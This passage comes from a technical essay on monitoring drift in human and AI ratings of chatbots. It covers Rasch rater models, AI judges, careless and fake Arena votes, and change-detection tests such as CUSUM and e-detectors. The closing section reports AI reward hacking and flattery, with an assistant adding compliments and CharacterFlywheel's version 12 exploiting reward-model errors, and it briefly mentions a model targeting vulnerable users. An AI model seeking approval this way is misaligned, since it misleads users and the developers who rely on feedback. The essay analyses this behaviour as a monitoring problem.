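Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, which noise alone would not cause, but the correlation was weak (rank correlation −0.12). The 153 people who scored low on both measures showed a stronger sign of change. A model trained on one such person's answers from a single session generally became less accurate over the following sessions. Tired or bored participants could produce the same pattern.

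Low model stability alone doesn't show that a person has changed, because 60 answers are not enough to determine exactly how someone decides. Boerstler and colleagues measured this problem with an artificial participant that always gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, broke ties by number of dependents, and so on. Although this rule never changed, models fitted to different sessions disagreed on about 11% of comparisons. Models fitted to real people disagreed on 17–20%, depending on the fitting method. More than half of the apparent change could therefore come from too few answers, and ordinary noise could explain some of the rest.

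If a developer retrains a reward model on each month's ratings, the May and June versions will disagree on some answers even if no rater has changed. To estimate how much disagreement to expect, the developer could split May's ratings at random, train one model on each half, and compare the two.

### Separating a strict rater from a weak answer

When raters give scores, they can also differ in severity, which is how harshly they score answers of a given quality. If one rater's average drops from 4.1 to 3.6 out of five, she may have become stricter or she may have received worse answers. Exam boards have the same problem with essays, and many use a statistical method from 1989 called the many-facet Rasch model. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, who apply it to AI models that label hate speech, write it as

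$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds that a rater gives a score of $k$ rather than the score just below it. It rises with $\theta_n$, the quality of answer $n$ (or, in their study, how hateful a comment is). It falls with $\alpha_j$, the severity of rater $j$, and with $\delta_i$, the difficulty of criterion $i$. For example, a high score may be harder to get for accuracy than for politeness. The term $\tau_k$ allows some steps on the scale, such as from four to five, to be harder than others.

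The basic model gives each rater one fixed severity. *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects* calls this assumption too strict, because a rater's severity probably fluctuates from one rating to the next. To detect a lasting change, the model must estimate a separate severity $\alpha_{j,t}$ for each rater $j$ in each period $t$. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* describes a version in which each period's severity depends on the one before, which keeps a rater's estimates from jumping around when there are few ratings.

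Suppose Ana and Ben accept or reject answers on a single criterion. If we set the criterion's difficulty and the threshold to zero, the log-odds of acceptance equal the answer's quality minus the rater's severity. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance of acceptance, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. In May and again in June, Ana and Ben both judge the same saved answers, along with new answers from a live assistant.

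| Rater | Saved answers, May | Saved answers, June | Live answers, May | Live answers, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 73% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| Ben | 50% | 50% | 50% | 73% |

Ana became stricter while the assistant improved. Her log-odds of accepting the saved answers, whose quality can't have changed, fell from 1 to 0, so her severity rose by 1. Her acceptance of live answers stayed at 73%, so their quality must also have risen by 1. Ben's severity stayed the same, and his log-odds on live answers rose from 0 to 1, which gives the same improvement. With live answers alone, we would have seen an improvement in Ben's ratings but not in Ana's.

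### Why raters need answers in common

Test designers call the saved answers in this example anchor items. The Rasch formula depends on quality minus severity, so it can't determine either one separately. Suppose Ana rated only one model's answers and Ben only another's. Adding 1 to Ana's severity and 1 to the quality of everything she rated would leave every predicted score unchanged. If they both rate some of the same answers, the difference in their scores on those answers must come from the raters. Ana and Cal can be compared even if they have no answers in common, as long as both share some with Ben.

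Comparing periods, unlike comparing raters, requires at least some answers to be rated in both periods. If everyone became stricter in June, you couldn't detect it from answers that Ana and Ben both rated for the first time in June, because poor answers would explain the low scores equally well.

In the Advanced Placement (AP) English literature exam for American high-school students, only one reader normally scored each essay. *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* (Wolfe, Myford and colleagues, 2007) tests a way to link these readers so their scoring could be compared. Experienced readers chose benchmark essays and agreed on scores for them, and the organizers gave copies to the other readers during the scoring. The team also recorded when readers started and finished each packet of essays, to track changes over time. A company that sends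 each AI answer to a single paid rater could link its raters in the same way by mixing saved answers into their weekly batches.

Anchors have problems too. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* points out that test items can change in difficulty as people become familiar with them. A rater may recognize a saved answer and remember the score they gave it. An answer that was correct in May could also be out of date by September, and a rater who marks it down for that reason has not become stricter. Using many anchors helps because a change in one will stand out from the rest.

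### Raters can drift without becoming harsher

Raters can change in ways other than severity. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, simulated raters who scored differently early or late in a project, raters who started to use mostly the middle or the ends of the scale, and raters who became more accurate with practice or less accurate with fatigue. They then tested whether Rasch methods could find the affected raters. For the first two kinds of change, the methods worked fairly well when the effects were moderate or large, and they flagged few unaffected raters. For practice and fatigue, they found more than half of the affected raters only when the effect was very large.

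These changes also occur in practice. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, examined scores from the 2002 AP literature exam. Some readers' accuracy changed significantly during scoring, and others changed how they used the scale.

Fatigue is hard to detect because it can leave a rater's average unchanged. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) adds a discrimination parameter $\phi$, which measures how strongly a rater's scores respond to quality. In the two-choice example above, the log-odds become $\phi(\theta - \alpha)$. With $\phi = 1$, a rater accepts a good answer that is 1 above their severity 73% of the time, and a poor answer that is 1 below it 27% of the time. If fatigue lowers $\phi$ to 0.5, those rates become 62% and 38%. The average stays at 50%, but the gap shrinks from 46 percentage points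 to 24. A dashboard that tracks average approval would not show the change, although the ratings would be much less useful for training.

The model lets $\phi$ change gradually as someone rates more items. It also lets a rating depend on the previous item, since an average answer may look worse right after an excellent one. Otherwise, a change in the order of the items could look like a change in the rater.

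### When the rater is an AI model

Companies and researchers increasingly use language models instead of people to score answers. These AI judges don't get tired, but their providers can withdraw or update them, as OpenAI apparently did with the GPT-4o snapshot in the previous section.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested twelve AI judges on 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, and fixed the analysis plan before collecting any data. On the same Portuguese essays, scored from 0 to 1,000, the strictest judge's average was 219 points below the mildest judge's. On the English essays, the judges' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as that of trained human raters. Yet each judge's scores correlated about equally well with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure severity, because taking 100 points off every essay's score leaves it unchanged.

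The study also compared five pairs of older and newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. Severity changed in all five comparisons, by up to 133 points, or 13% of the scale. A school that upgraded its judge between two terms could see scores drop by that much even if its students wrote as well as before. Replacing the judge behind an assistant's quality dashboard could have the same effect. Agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five comparisons, although Sunkavalli had expected it to stay the same. The study measured agreement with a statistic that, unlike a correlation, is sensitive to severity.

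Anchors also help here. When the old and new versions of a judge scored the same 20 essays, the comparison detected four of the five changes. Detecting the smallest would have required about 100 essays. Adjusting each judge's scores to match human scores on anchor essays nearly eliminated a false drop of 133 points, but it didn't resolve disagreements about individual essays. Averaging several scores from the same judge didn't improve accuracy, because averaging reduces random variation but doesn't remove the judge's bias.

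This study is a preprint by a single researcher. All the judges ran on Amazon Bedrock, so some of the differences between versions may come from how Amazon ran the models, though anyone using those judges would have seen the same change in scores. Sachdeva and Boudol also found large differences in severity on a very different task. They placed AI raters on a human scale using 70 social media comments, each labelled by more than 200 people. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be less likely to call a comment hateful (a correlation of 0.52). If this holds for other tasks, repeatedly upgrading a judge could produce a steady trend in scores that looks like a real change in what it is judging.

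### How many careless votes does it take?

Public sites can't train their voters or choose what those voters rate. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced some of 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes with random ones to simulate voters who click without reading. They checked the rankings of three of the 64 models. With 10% random votes, one model rose from 39th to 34th place, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st. With 5%, none of the three moved more than two places.

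If 10% of votes are random, a model that would win 70% of its contests wins 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68% of them. Every model's win rate moves toward 50% by the same proportion, so with enough votes the order would hardly change. The five-place moves probably reflect small vote counts and closely matched models, since the three models together appeared in less than 10% of the votes. Zhao and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how many Arena voters are careless.

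Careless ratings have a more direct effect on thumbs-up rates. Suppose approval is 81%, and a new group of users presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down at random. If they contribute 10% of the ratings, approval drops to about 78%. They would have to contribute almost a fifth for approval to fall to 75%, as in the first section's example. A redesign that makes people click a button to continue could cause a change that large, but a developer would probably notice it in the number of ratings.

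### Careless votes and honest close calls

Honest raters disagree too, so removing people who often disagree with others can remove honest raters. Zhao and colleagues had four computer science students rate answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve education. The students were committed to the task and had unlimited time, but their agreement was low on every criterion, with a kappa of at most 0.27 and often close to zero. On Arena, Chiang and colleagues asked experts to check the facts in a sample of contests and cast their own votes. Two experts agreed with each other on 79% of contests in one comparison and 90% in another, while ordinary voters agreed with an expert on 73–83%.

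If two answers are equally good, careful voters will split evenly between them, and so will people who toss a coin, so no test can tell the two groups apart from those votes. The groups differ when one answer is clearly better. Suppose a voter judges ten pairs in which the stronger model usually wins 90% of votes. A careful voter would pick the weaker model about once, and a careless voter about five times. If careful voters follow the usual odds, only about one in 600 would pick the weaker model five times or more. To find careless voters, a platform should therefore look at pairs with a clear favorite, and a company with paid raters can insert such pairs on purpose. The kidney study did this with patients who would gain no years of life and were certain to reject the transplant.

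Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each voter's overall ranking of the models with everyone else's, because people who disagree about individual answers tend to agree more about which systems are better. They also suggest asking voters to explain their choices, which might make them think harder. Many visitors won't cast enough votes for the first method or make the effort needed for the second.

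### Testing a voter's record

Chiang and colleagues describe a test that compares each new voter with past votes on the same pairs. Record a vote as 0 if it goes to the first model in the pair and 1 if it goes to the second. For a voter's $i$th vote, calculate

$$p_i = \frac{1 + \text{number of past votes at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of past votes}}$$

A small $p_i$ means the vote was unusual. The test combines the $p_i$ values into one number, $M = -2\sum \log p_i$, and flags the voter if $M$ is too large to be plausibly due to chance. It does this at five random points in the voter's first 100 votes, so that nobody can plan around the checks.

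If a rater casts ten votes on pairs where the second model won 10% of past votes, each vote for the second model has a $p_i$ of about 0.1 and adds 4.6 to $M$, while each vote for the first has a $p_i$ of 1 and adds nothing. At the study's stricter setting, the limit after ten votes is about 35. Someone who always picks the second model reaches 46 and gets flagged. Someone who votes by coin toss typically reaches about 23 and passes, even though counting the unusual votes would make that record look very suspicious. The method assumes that $p_i$ can take any value between 0 and 1, and it becomes too lenient when there are only two possible values. The formula also never counts a vote for the first model as unusual, even when nearly everyone preferred the second.

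The team tried the test on 25 users whose prompts were obviously repetitive or meaningless, such as typing "hi" 100 times, and 25 who seemed normal. At the stricter setting, it flagged 13 of the first group and one of the second. The paper reports a true positive rate of 90%, but that figure is roughly the share of flagged users who were anomalous. The test missed 12 of the 25 anomalous users, mostly people who behaved normally some of the time.

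Those results would be less useful on a site where few voters are anomalous. If 20 of 1,000 voters were anomalous, the test would, at the same rates, find about ten of them and also flag about 39 normal voters. A platform that deleted every flagged record might therefore delete mostly honest votes. The true rates could be quite different, though, because these come from only 25 people in each group.

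Deleting unusual votes can also hide a shift. If voters' standards rise, honest newcomers will vote differently from people who voted a year ago, and a filter built on the old votes may remove the people whose votes show the change. A platform can reduce this risk by comparing voters with others from the same month and by checking whether the trend looks the same with and without the flagged votes.

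### Fake votes and AI-written ratings

Someone who wants to promote a model will vote for it consistently, which does more damage than voting at random. In a simulation by Zhao and colleagues, giving 10% of the votes to a chosen model raised it four to nine places, depending on the model. Arena limits votes per network address and uses software to block automated visitors, but the team still submitted 100 automated votes in October 2024. They made them all ties to avoid distorting the results.

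Manipulation of this kind should mainly affect comparisons that include one particular model, whereas a general rise in standards also affects comparisons that don't. A sudden rise in one model's ratings, mainly among new voters, is more suspicious, although a real improvement or an influx of enthusiastic new users could look similar. A real improvement, at least, is less likely if the model is frozen.

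A paid rater might also use an AI model to produce the ratings. Repeated items would probably not reveal this, because AI judges tend to be consistent with themselves. In Sunkavalli's study, averaging two scores or fewer was enough to make a judge's results highly repeatable. Questions with an obvious answer would probably not help either, since a capable model would get them right. Comparing the rater's scores on anchor answers with those of widely used AI models may work better. If the rater's severity suddenly shifts to match one model's, and the rater starts making the same unusual mistakes as that model, the ratings may no longer come from a person.

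If many raters used the same AI model, their mistakes would be similar, so collecting more ratings wouldn't cancel them out. The high agreement between raters would look like good quality. An update to the model could also make all of these raters stricter on the same day.

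## Which statistical tests raise the alarm, and how soon?

Once a developer has dealt with careless and fake ratings, a program can watch the approval rate and raise an alarm when it falls. The average run length is the average number of ratings before a false alarm, and the detection delay is the number of ratings between a real shift and the alarm. With any given test, a developer can increase the average run length only by accepting a longer delay, because waiting for stronger evidence prevents some false alarms but also postpones the alarm for a real shift.

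### Why checking every day causes false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if you run it once. A developer who tests each day's approval against the spring average runs it 365 times a year and will get about 18 false alarms even if nothing changes. The chance of at least one in the first 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

Testing all the ratings collected so far, instead of only the latest day's, reduces false alarms from repeated testing but doesn't eliminate them. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) simulated 100 random numbers with a true average of zero and ran a 5% test after the 20th number and after each one that followed. At least one of the 81 tests wrongly reported a change in about 23% of simulations. With 81 separate samples, the figure would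 have been 98.4%.

A stricter significance level, such as 0.1%, would produce a false alarm about once every three years, but it would miss most real shifts. With 100 ratings a day, chance alone moves daily approval by about 4 points. If approval fell from 80% to 76%, the test would raise an alarm on only one or two days in a hundred. It uses only one day's ratings at a time, so evidence from a month of slightly low days never accumulates.

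### CUSUM, one rating at a time

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small pieces of evidence. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for quality control in factories. It keeps a running score $S$, which starts at zero and changes with each rating:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{P(\text{rating } t \text{ after a shift})}{P(\text{rating } t \text{ before a shift})}\right)$$

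The logarithm is positive for ratings that are more likely after a shift than before it, and negative for ratings that are less likely. The score can't go below zero, so a long run of good ratings can't offset a later fall. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold $h$.

Suppose approval is normally 80% and the developer wants to detect a fall to 76%. A thumbs-up adds ln(0.76/0.80) = −0.051, and a thumbs-down adds ln(0.24/0.20) = +0.182. Starting from zero, one thumbs-down takes the score to 0.182. Three thumbs-ups bring it down to about 0.03, and a fourth returns it to zero. At 80% approval, four thumbs-ups arrive for each thumbs-down, so the score keeps returning to zero. At 76%, only about 3.2 arrive for each thumbs-down, so the score climbs.

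Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, a survey of these methods, give a simple rule for the threshold. Setting $h$ to the logarithm of the desired run length guarantees at least that run length on average. For 100,000 ratings, $h$ is ln(100,000) ≈ 11.5. After a fall to 76%, each rating raises the score by an average of

$$0.76 \times (-0.0513) + 0.24 \times 0.1823 \approx 0.0048$$

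This average gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the distribution of ratings differs between the two situations. The delay is therefore about 11.5/0.0048, or 2,400 ratings. If the ratings are independent and the developer knows both approval rates, no method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay.

A test with an average run length of 100,000 ratings can raise a false alarm well before the 100,000th. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the wait for a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution. If the average is exactly 100,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 10,000 ratings is about 10%.

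The guarantee is also very conservative in this example. By a standard approximation, the average run length at a threshold of 11.5 is more than 20 million ratings. A threshold of about 6 would give an average run length of 100,000 ratings and cut the delay to about 1,100. Developers can find such a threshold by simulating ratings at 80% approval, as Halme and Koivunen do for their examples. The calculations below use 11.5 unless otherwise noted.

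### Shifts of the wrong size

A CUSUM designed for a fall to 76% also responds to other falls, but not equally well. The table gives approximate results for this CUSUM.

| True approval | Average change in score per rating | Average number of ratings until an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (no shift) | −0.0046 | more than 20 million |
| 79% | −0.0022 | 250,000 |
| 78% | +0.0001 | 13,000 |
| 76% | +0.0048 | 2,400 |
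| 70% | +0.0188 | 600 |

Larger falls trigger the alarm sooner. After a fall of one point, the score still tends to return to zero, so the alarm depends on a long run of unfavorable feedback occurring by chance. A developer who wants to detect such small falls needs a second chart designed for them, and detecting improvements requires a chart designed for rises.

The table also shows the effect of a wrong baseline. An approval rate estimated from 1,000 ratings is typically off by about 1.3 points. If the true rate was 79% all along, a false alarm would come after about 250,000 ratings instead of 20 million.

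### How long it takes to collect 2,400 ratings

A popular product might collect 2,400 ratings in minutes, but a small one could take years. The Google study had about 200 thumbs ratings in nine weeks, and at that rate 2,400 would take about two years.

Implicit signals arrive faster but contain more errors. Suppose a classifier reads every exchange, correctly flags 70% of the dissatisfied users, and wrongly flags 10% of the satisfied ones. A fall in satisfaction from 80% to 76% then raises the share of flagged exchanges from 22% to only 24.4%. Detecting this takes about 7,000 exchanges, compared with 2,400 thumbs ratings. But if only 0.6% of exchanges get a rating, as at Google, collecting 2,400 ratings takes 400,000 exchanges, so the classifier would be much faster, provided nobody updates the classifier.

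Late feedback can also make the most recent day look worse than it was. Suppose one day's answers eventually get 800 thumbs-ups and 200 thumbs-downs, or 80% positive. If unhappy users respond at once but half of the happy ones respond days later, the first day's figure is 400 out of 600, or 67%, and the same thing happens every day. To avoid this, the developer can count only ratings that arrive within a fixed time of the answer, such as 24 hours, and compare them with earlier ratings collected the same way. Some outcomes can't be measured quickly. If the signal is whether a user is still active after 30 days, the alarm must come at least 30 days after the shift.

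When feedback is too sparse, a company can pay raters, though they probably can't cover every topic at once. Halme and Koivunen describe a rule for monitoring many data streams while observing only one at a time. Raters following this rule would judge answers on one topic until that topic's CUSUM score returned to zero, then move to the next. Most topics would need only a few ratings per visit, but raters would stay on a topic whose score kept rising. The rule has good theoretical properties, but the evidence for it comes from mathematics and simulation, not from ratings of language models.

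### A shift in 2% of users

Suppose approval falls from 80% to 76% among 2% of users and stays the same for everyone else. The overall rate drops 0.08 points, to 79.92%. The next section describes a model that targets a vulnerable 2% of its users. That could be even harder to notice if those users like the answers.

Even a CUSUM designed to detect a fall to 79.92% would rise by only about 0.000002 per rating on average, so it would need about 5.8 million ratings to raise the alarm. If the developer charts the group separately, the alarm takes only 2,400 of the group's ratings, which arrive within about 120,000 ratings overall. Delay grows with the inverse square of the shift's size, so diluting a shift 50-fold multiplies the required ratings by roughly 2,500. A separate chart for a group that supplies one rating in 50 multiplies the total only by 50.

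The developer has to know which group to watch, though. Users in a crisis may not share a language, country or subscription type. If they make up half of a charted group, the shift in that group is 2 points instead of 4, and even a chart designed to detect a 2-point fall needs about four times as many ratings from the group.

### Watching many groups at once

If each user belongs to only one group, false alarms across all fifty charts are still at least 100,000 ratings apart on average with the same threshold. The larger number of charts doesn't make false alarms more frequent than this because the average chart gets only a fiftieth of the ratings.

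Detection takes longer when groups overlap. If each rating counts toward 20 charts, for instance one for the user's language, one for the topic and one for each combination, the threshold has to rise by ln(20), from 11.5 to 14.5. This increases the delay by about a quarter, from 2,400 of the group's ratings to 3,000. The threshold rises only with the logarithm of the number of charts, so adding charts usually adds little delay. The main obstacle is small groups, since one that provides 0.01% of ratings would supply 2,400 only after 24 million ratings overall.

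In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) discuss the same choice for a tool that predicts which hospital patients will return within 30 days. Its average accuracy can stay the same while accuracy for one group gets worse. Monitoring each group would reveal this, but the hospital would need enough data to set a threshold for each one, and correcting for multiple tests might cancel some of the benefit. Their tests used simulated patients. The tool also influences who gets a follow-up appointment, and therefore who returns, so the raw accuracy figures are misleading. A later section covers how to test whether a model caused a change in its own data.

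Determining which groups have changed is harder than detecting that something has. In *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) study the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported groups that haven't changed. If a method eventually gives a false alarm, its worst-case false discovery rate is 100%, because when no group has changed and the developer reports the results at the first alarm, every reported group is wrong, however long the alarm took.

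One proposal is to limit the error relative to the expected monitoring time. With a limit of one in 100,000 per time step, a developer who expects to monitor for 10,000 steps can keep the false discovery rate to at most 10%. One of the proposed methods requires less evidence from each group when several groups show evidence together. If five do, each needs only a fifth of the evidence a single group would need. In simulations with fixed change times, this method found more of the real changes than an adjusted CUSUM and reported them sooner.

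### Ratings that move together

CUSUM's guarantee assumes that ratings are independent. In practice, ratings from the same week tend to move together, as they did on Chatbot Arena.

Suppose a product gets 10,000 ratings a week and an outage lowers approval to 77% for one week. The CUSUM score rises by about 24 points that week, more than twice the threshold, although nothing has permanently changed. If weekly approval normally varies by about 1.5 points, a week this bad will occur about once a year, so the chart would raise a false alarm at least once every 450,000 ratings or so, rather than once every 20 million.

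The developer can treat each week as a single observation and measure how much past weeks have varied. If the developer accepts a false alarm about every 100 weeks, a 4-point fall in approval would usually raise the alarm within two weeks, and a 2-point fall in about five. Collecting more ratings each week would barely shorten these delays, because most of the variation comes from conditions that affect the whole week's ratings. Subtracting a frozen model's approval in the same week would help more, since an outage, for example, probably affects both models.

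Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that dependence is a basic feature of these systems, since users adapt to earlier answers and their feedback can influence later prompts. Xie recommends change detection on scores such as agreement with external feedback or how often people correct the model. This is a position paper and doesn't test the proposal.

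### Windows that adjust their own length

CUSUM needs a known baseline and a chosen shift size, but ADWIN (adaptive windowing) needs neither. Bifet and Gavaldà introduced ADWIN in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (2007) so that users wouldn't have to guess how fast their data would change.

ADWIN keeps a window of recent ratings and tries different ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a limit $\varepsilon$, it drops the older ratings. For $n_0$ older and $n_1$ newer ratings, the basic limit is

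$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}}$$

where $\delta$ limits the chance of a false alarm at each check. The window grows while approval is stable and shrinks after a change. With 100,000 older ratings and $\delta$ at 1%, a fall of 4 points exceeds the limit after about 5,800 new ratings. That is more than twice CUSUM's delay, partly because ADWIN doesn't know the baseline or the size of the fall.

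The guarantee applies to each check separately, so the developer can't use it directly to predict how many false alarms will occur in a year. It also requires the ratings to be independent, so a bad week can trigger a cut here too. Once ADWIN drops the older ratings, the new level becomes its baseline. A series of small falls could therefore leave approval far below its level at launch, and the developer would notice only by keeping a record of each cut. The paper was published long before AI assistants existed, so its results don't show how well the method works on ratings of assistants.

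### Tests that allow continuous checking

A 95% confidence interval is valid at a sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each rating, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so the developer can check the results as often as they like and stop at any time. After 10,000 ratings at 80% approval, an ordinary interval is about ±0.8 points, while the interval from a confidence sequence tuned to that sample size is about ±1.2 points.

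Confidence sequences suit A/B tests, where a team wants to stop as soon as one version is clearly better. They are less suited to detecting a late change, because they average all ratings since the start. If approval falls to 76% after 100,000 ratings at 80%, the average falls so slowly that the same sequence would need about 11,000 more ratings to exclude 80%.

E-detectors solve this by starting a new test at every rating. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) explains the idea through gambling. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that approval is at least 80%. Each thumbs-up multiplies her money by 0.95 and each thumbs-down by 1.2. (CUSUM adds the logarithms of these two numbers.) At exactly 80% approval, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 1, so she can't expect to make a profit. At 76% it is 1.01, and her money tends to grow.

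Suppose a new gambler starts with one dollar at every rating, and we add up all the gamblers' money. As long as approval is at least 80%, the expected total is at most one dollar per rating. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches 100,000 dollars, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 100,000 ratings.

This argument holds even if ratings depend on one another, as long as the chance of a thumbs-up, given everything that has happened so far, never falls below 80%. Shin and colleagues extend it to any score with fixed limits, such as one to five stars. The developer can also average several e-detectors designed for falls of different sizes. With an average of four, any one of them needs at most four times as much evidence to raise the alarm. A factor of four adds 1.4 to the threshold on CUSUM's logarithmic scale, which lengthens the delay by about 12%.

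E-detectors can still raise an alarm over a temporary bad week, though. If the detector tests whether approval is always at least 80% and approval drops to 77% during an outage, the alarm is technically correct. A developer who wants to ignore such weeks could test whether approval is at least 77%, but then a lasting fall to 76% would take about 41,000 ratings to detect.

Shin and colleagues tested the method on the scores of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They set an average run length of at least 1,000 games, and the method detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. They didn't test it on people's ratings of language models.

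### Monitoring text and reward-model scores

Every conversation has text, though most have no rating. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) proposes monitoring the text when user feedback isn't available in time. A language model converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings. An algorithm then groups the older messages into clusters and assigns each new message to the nearest one. A change in the share of messages in each cluster means the text has shifted.

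The team measures the difference between the old shares $P$ and the new shares $Q$ by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $M$ is the average of the two sets of shares. With logarithms to base 2, it ranges from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. If the two clusters were coding and personal advice, the first section's move from a 70/30 mix to 50/50 would give a divergence of only 0.03, although it cut approval by 6 points. The number alone doesn't show whether a change matters or could be chance. As with retrained reward models, comparing random halves of the older data shows how much chance contributes.

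Gupta and colleagues tried six kinds of embedding on newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews. Word2Vec, an older method based on single words, consistently detected changes poorly, while two OpenAI embeddings and Google's Universal Sentence Encoder did well. Adding clusters beyond about six to ten did little to improve sensitivity. The experiments didn't involve ratings, and most of the team worked for Fiddler AI, which sells this kind of monitoring. Clustering can also miss changes within a topic. If tax questions become harder, each cluster's share of the questions stays the same.

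Reward-model scores are easier to compare because each answer gets a single number. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. If 30% of May's answers scored below zero and 36% of June's did, the gap is at least 6 percentage points. With 10,000 independent answers from each month, a gap of about 2 points is significant at the 5% level.

Repeating this test every day would again cause false alarms. Ackerman and colleagues use change point models, which compare the data before and after every possible date and adjust the threshold over time to keep the false alarm rate constant. They tried this on a classifier of handwritten digits by introducing a digit it had never seen and monitoring its confidence. Their experiments didn't use reward models or human feedback.

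Monitoring text or reward-model scores can reveal changes in the prompts and answers, but not in the raters' standards. If a fixed reward model's scores stay the same while thumbs-up ratings fall, the raters or the interface may have changed, or the answers may have become worse in a way the reward model can't detect.

A language model asked to read the dashboard and decide when something has changed can raise the alarm too early. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tested this by giving GLM-5.2 hourly summaries of a computing service and asking it after each day whether the service had changed. In one group of 46 deployments, it answered "changed" too early in 57% of cases. In three other groups, the figure was between 71% and 100%. User ratings might give different results, but a developer should measure a model's false alarm rate before relying on it.

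### Detecting changes in side-by-side votes

For a single pair of models, CUSUM works the same way on votes as on thumbs ratings. If the current assistant normally beats a frozen version in 60% of votes, CUSUM takes about 3,500 votes to detect a fall to 56%.

The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of models, a problem addressed by research on dueling bandits. A dueling bandit algorithm repeatedly shows someone two options and learns which one they prefer, aiming to show the best option as often as possible. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2022) studies the case where preferences change abruptly at unknown times.

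The Monitored Dueling Bandits method keeps a window of recent votes for each pair of options. It counts how often the first option won in the older and newer halves of the window, and restarts learning if the counts differ by more than a threshold. If the window holds 2,000 votes and a model's win rate falls from 60% to 50%, the counts should differ by about 100 once the newer half contains only votes from after the change. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 22, so a threshold of 90 would detect most such changes with few false alarms.

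The method needs a window for every pair, so 20 models require 190 windows. Filling the newer half of all of them after a change would take 190,000 votes in this example. A related method, DETECT, monitors only the pairs that include the apparent best model, which requires 19 windows. It could miss a change between two weaker models, but that matters little if the aim is to find the best one.

Both methods assume that votes are independent and that every vote picks a winner. Arena allows ties and "both are bad" votes, which a developer would have to discard or analyze separately. Discarding them would hide a rise in standards like the one on Arena. Kolpaczki and colleagues prove limits on how often their algorithms show an inferior option and compare the algorithms with others, but don't test them on votes about language models.

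A developer who already has a complete record can look for past changes instead. Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, assume that Bradley–Terry scores stay constant between sudden jumps. Their algorithms divide the record into periods and estimate when the jumps occurred. This could help match a change in the rankings to a model update or a redesign of the voting page. It would work less well for a gradual change, which has no single date.

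## How can a model change the feedback it receives?

A statistical alarm shows that ratings have changed, but not whether the deployed model changed them. A model can change ratings by giving answers that win approval without being better, by driving some users away and keeping others, or by changing what people want and how they judge. All three affect the feedback, but only the last is a change of preference.

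Suppose 70% of an assistant's ratings are thumbs-up, and after an update the share rises to 76% and stays there. The new version may just end every answer with a compliment, so users approve more often even though the advice is no more accurate.

The update may also have driven away many of the most critical users. Approval would then rise because the mix of users changed (a composition change), without anyone changing how they judge responses.

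Finally, users who were once indifferent to compliments may have come to want them. Of the three changes, only this one would alter the ratings if the same people rated last year's saved answers again. In the first section's formula, approval-seeking answers change $P(y \mid x)$, a different set of users changes $P(u \mid x,y)$, and new preferences change $P(v \mid x,y,u)$.

### Approval without better answers

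Meta lets people on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger chat with AI characters. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind them, trained partly on conversations with earlier versions. On users' conversations, the team's reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On conversations from inside the company, the figure was 43.7%. In a week-long test with randomly assigned users, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Version 12 also used far more emojis. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and it now tries to keep each new version's win rate on users' conversations below 65%.

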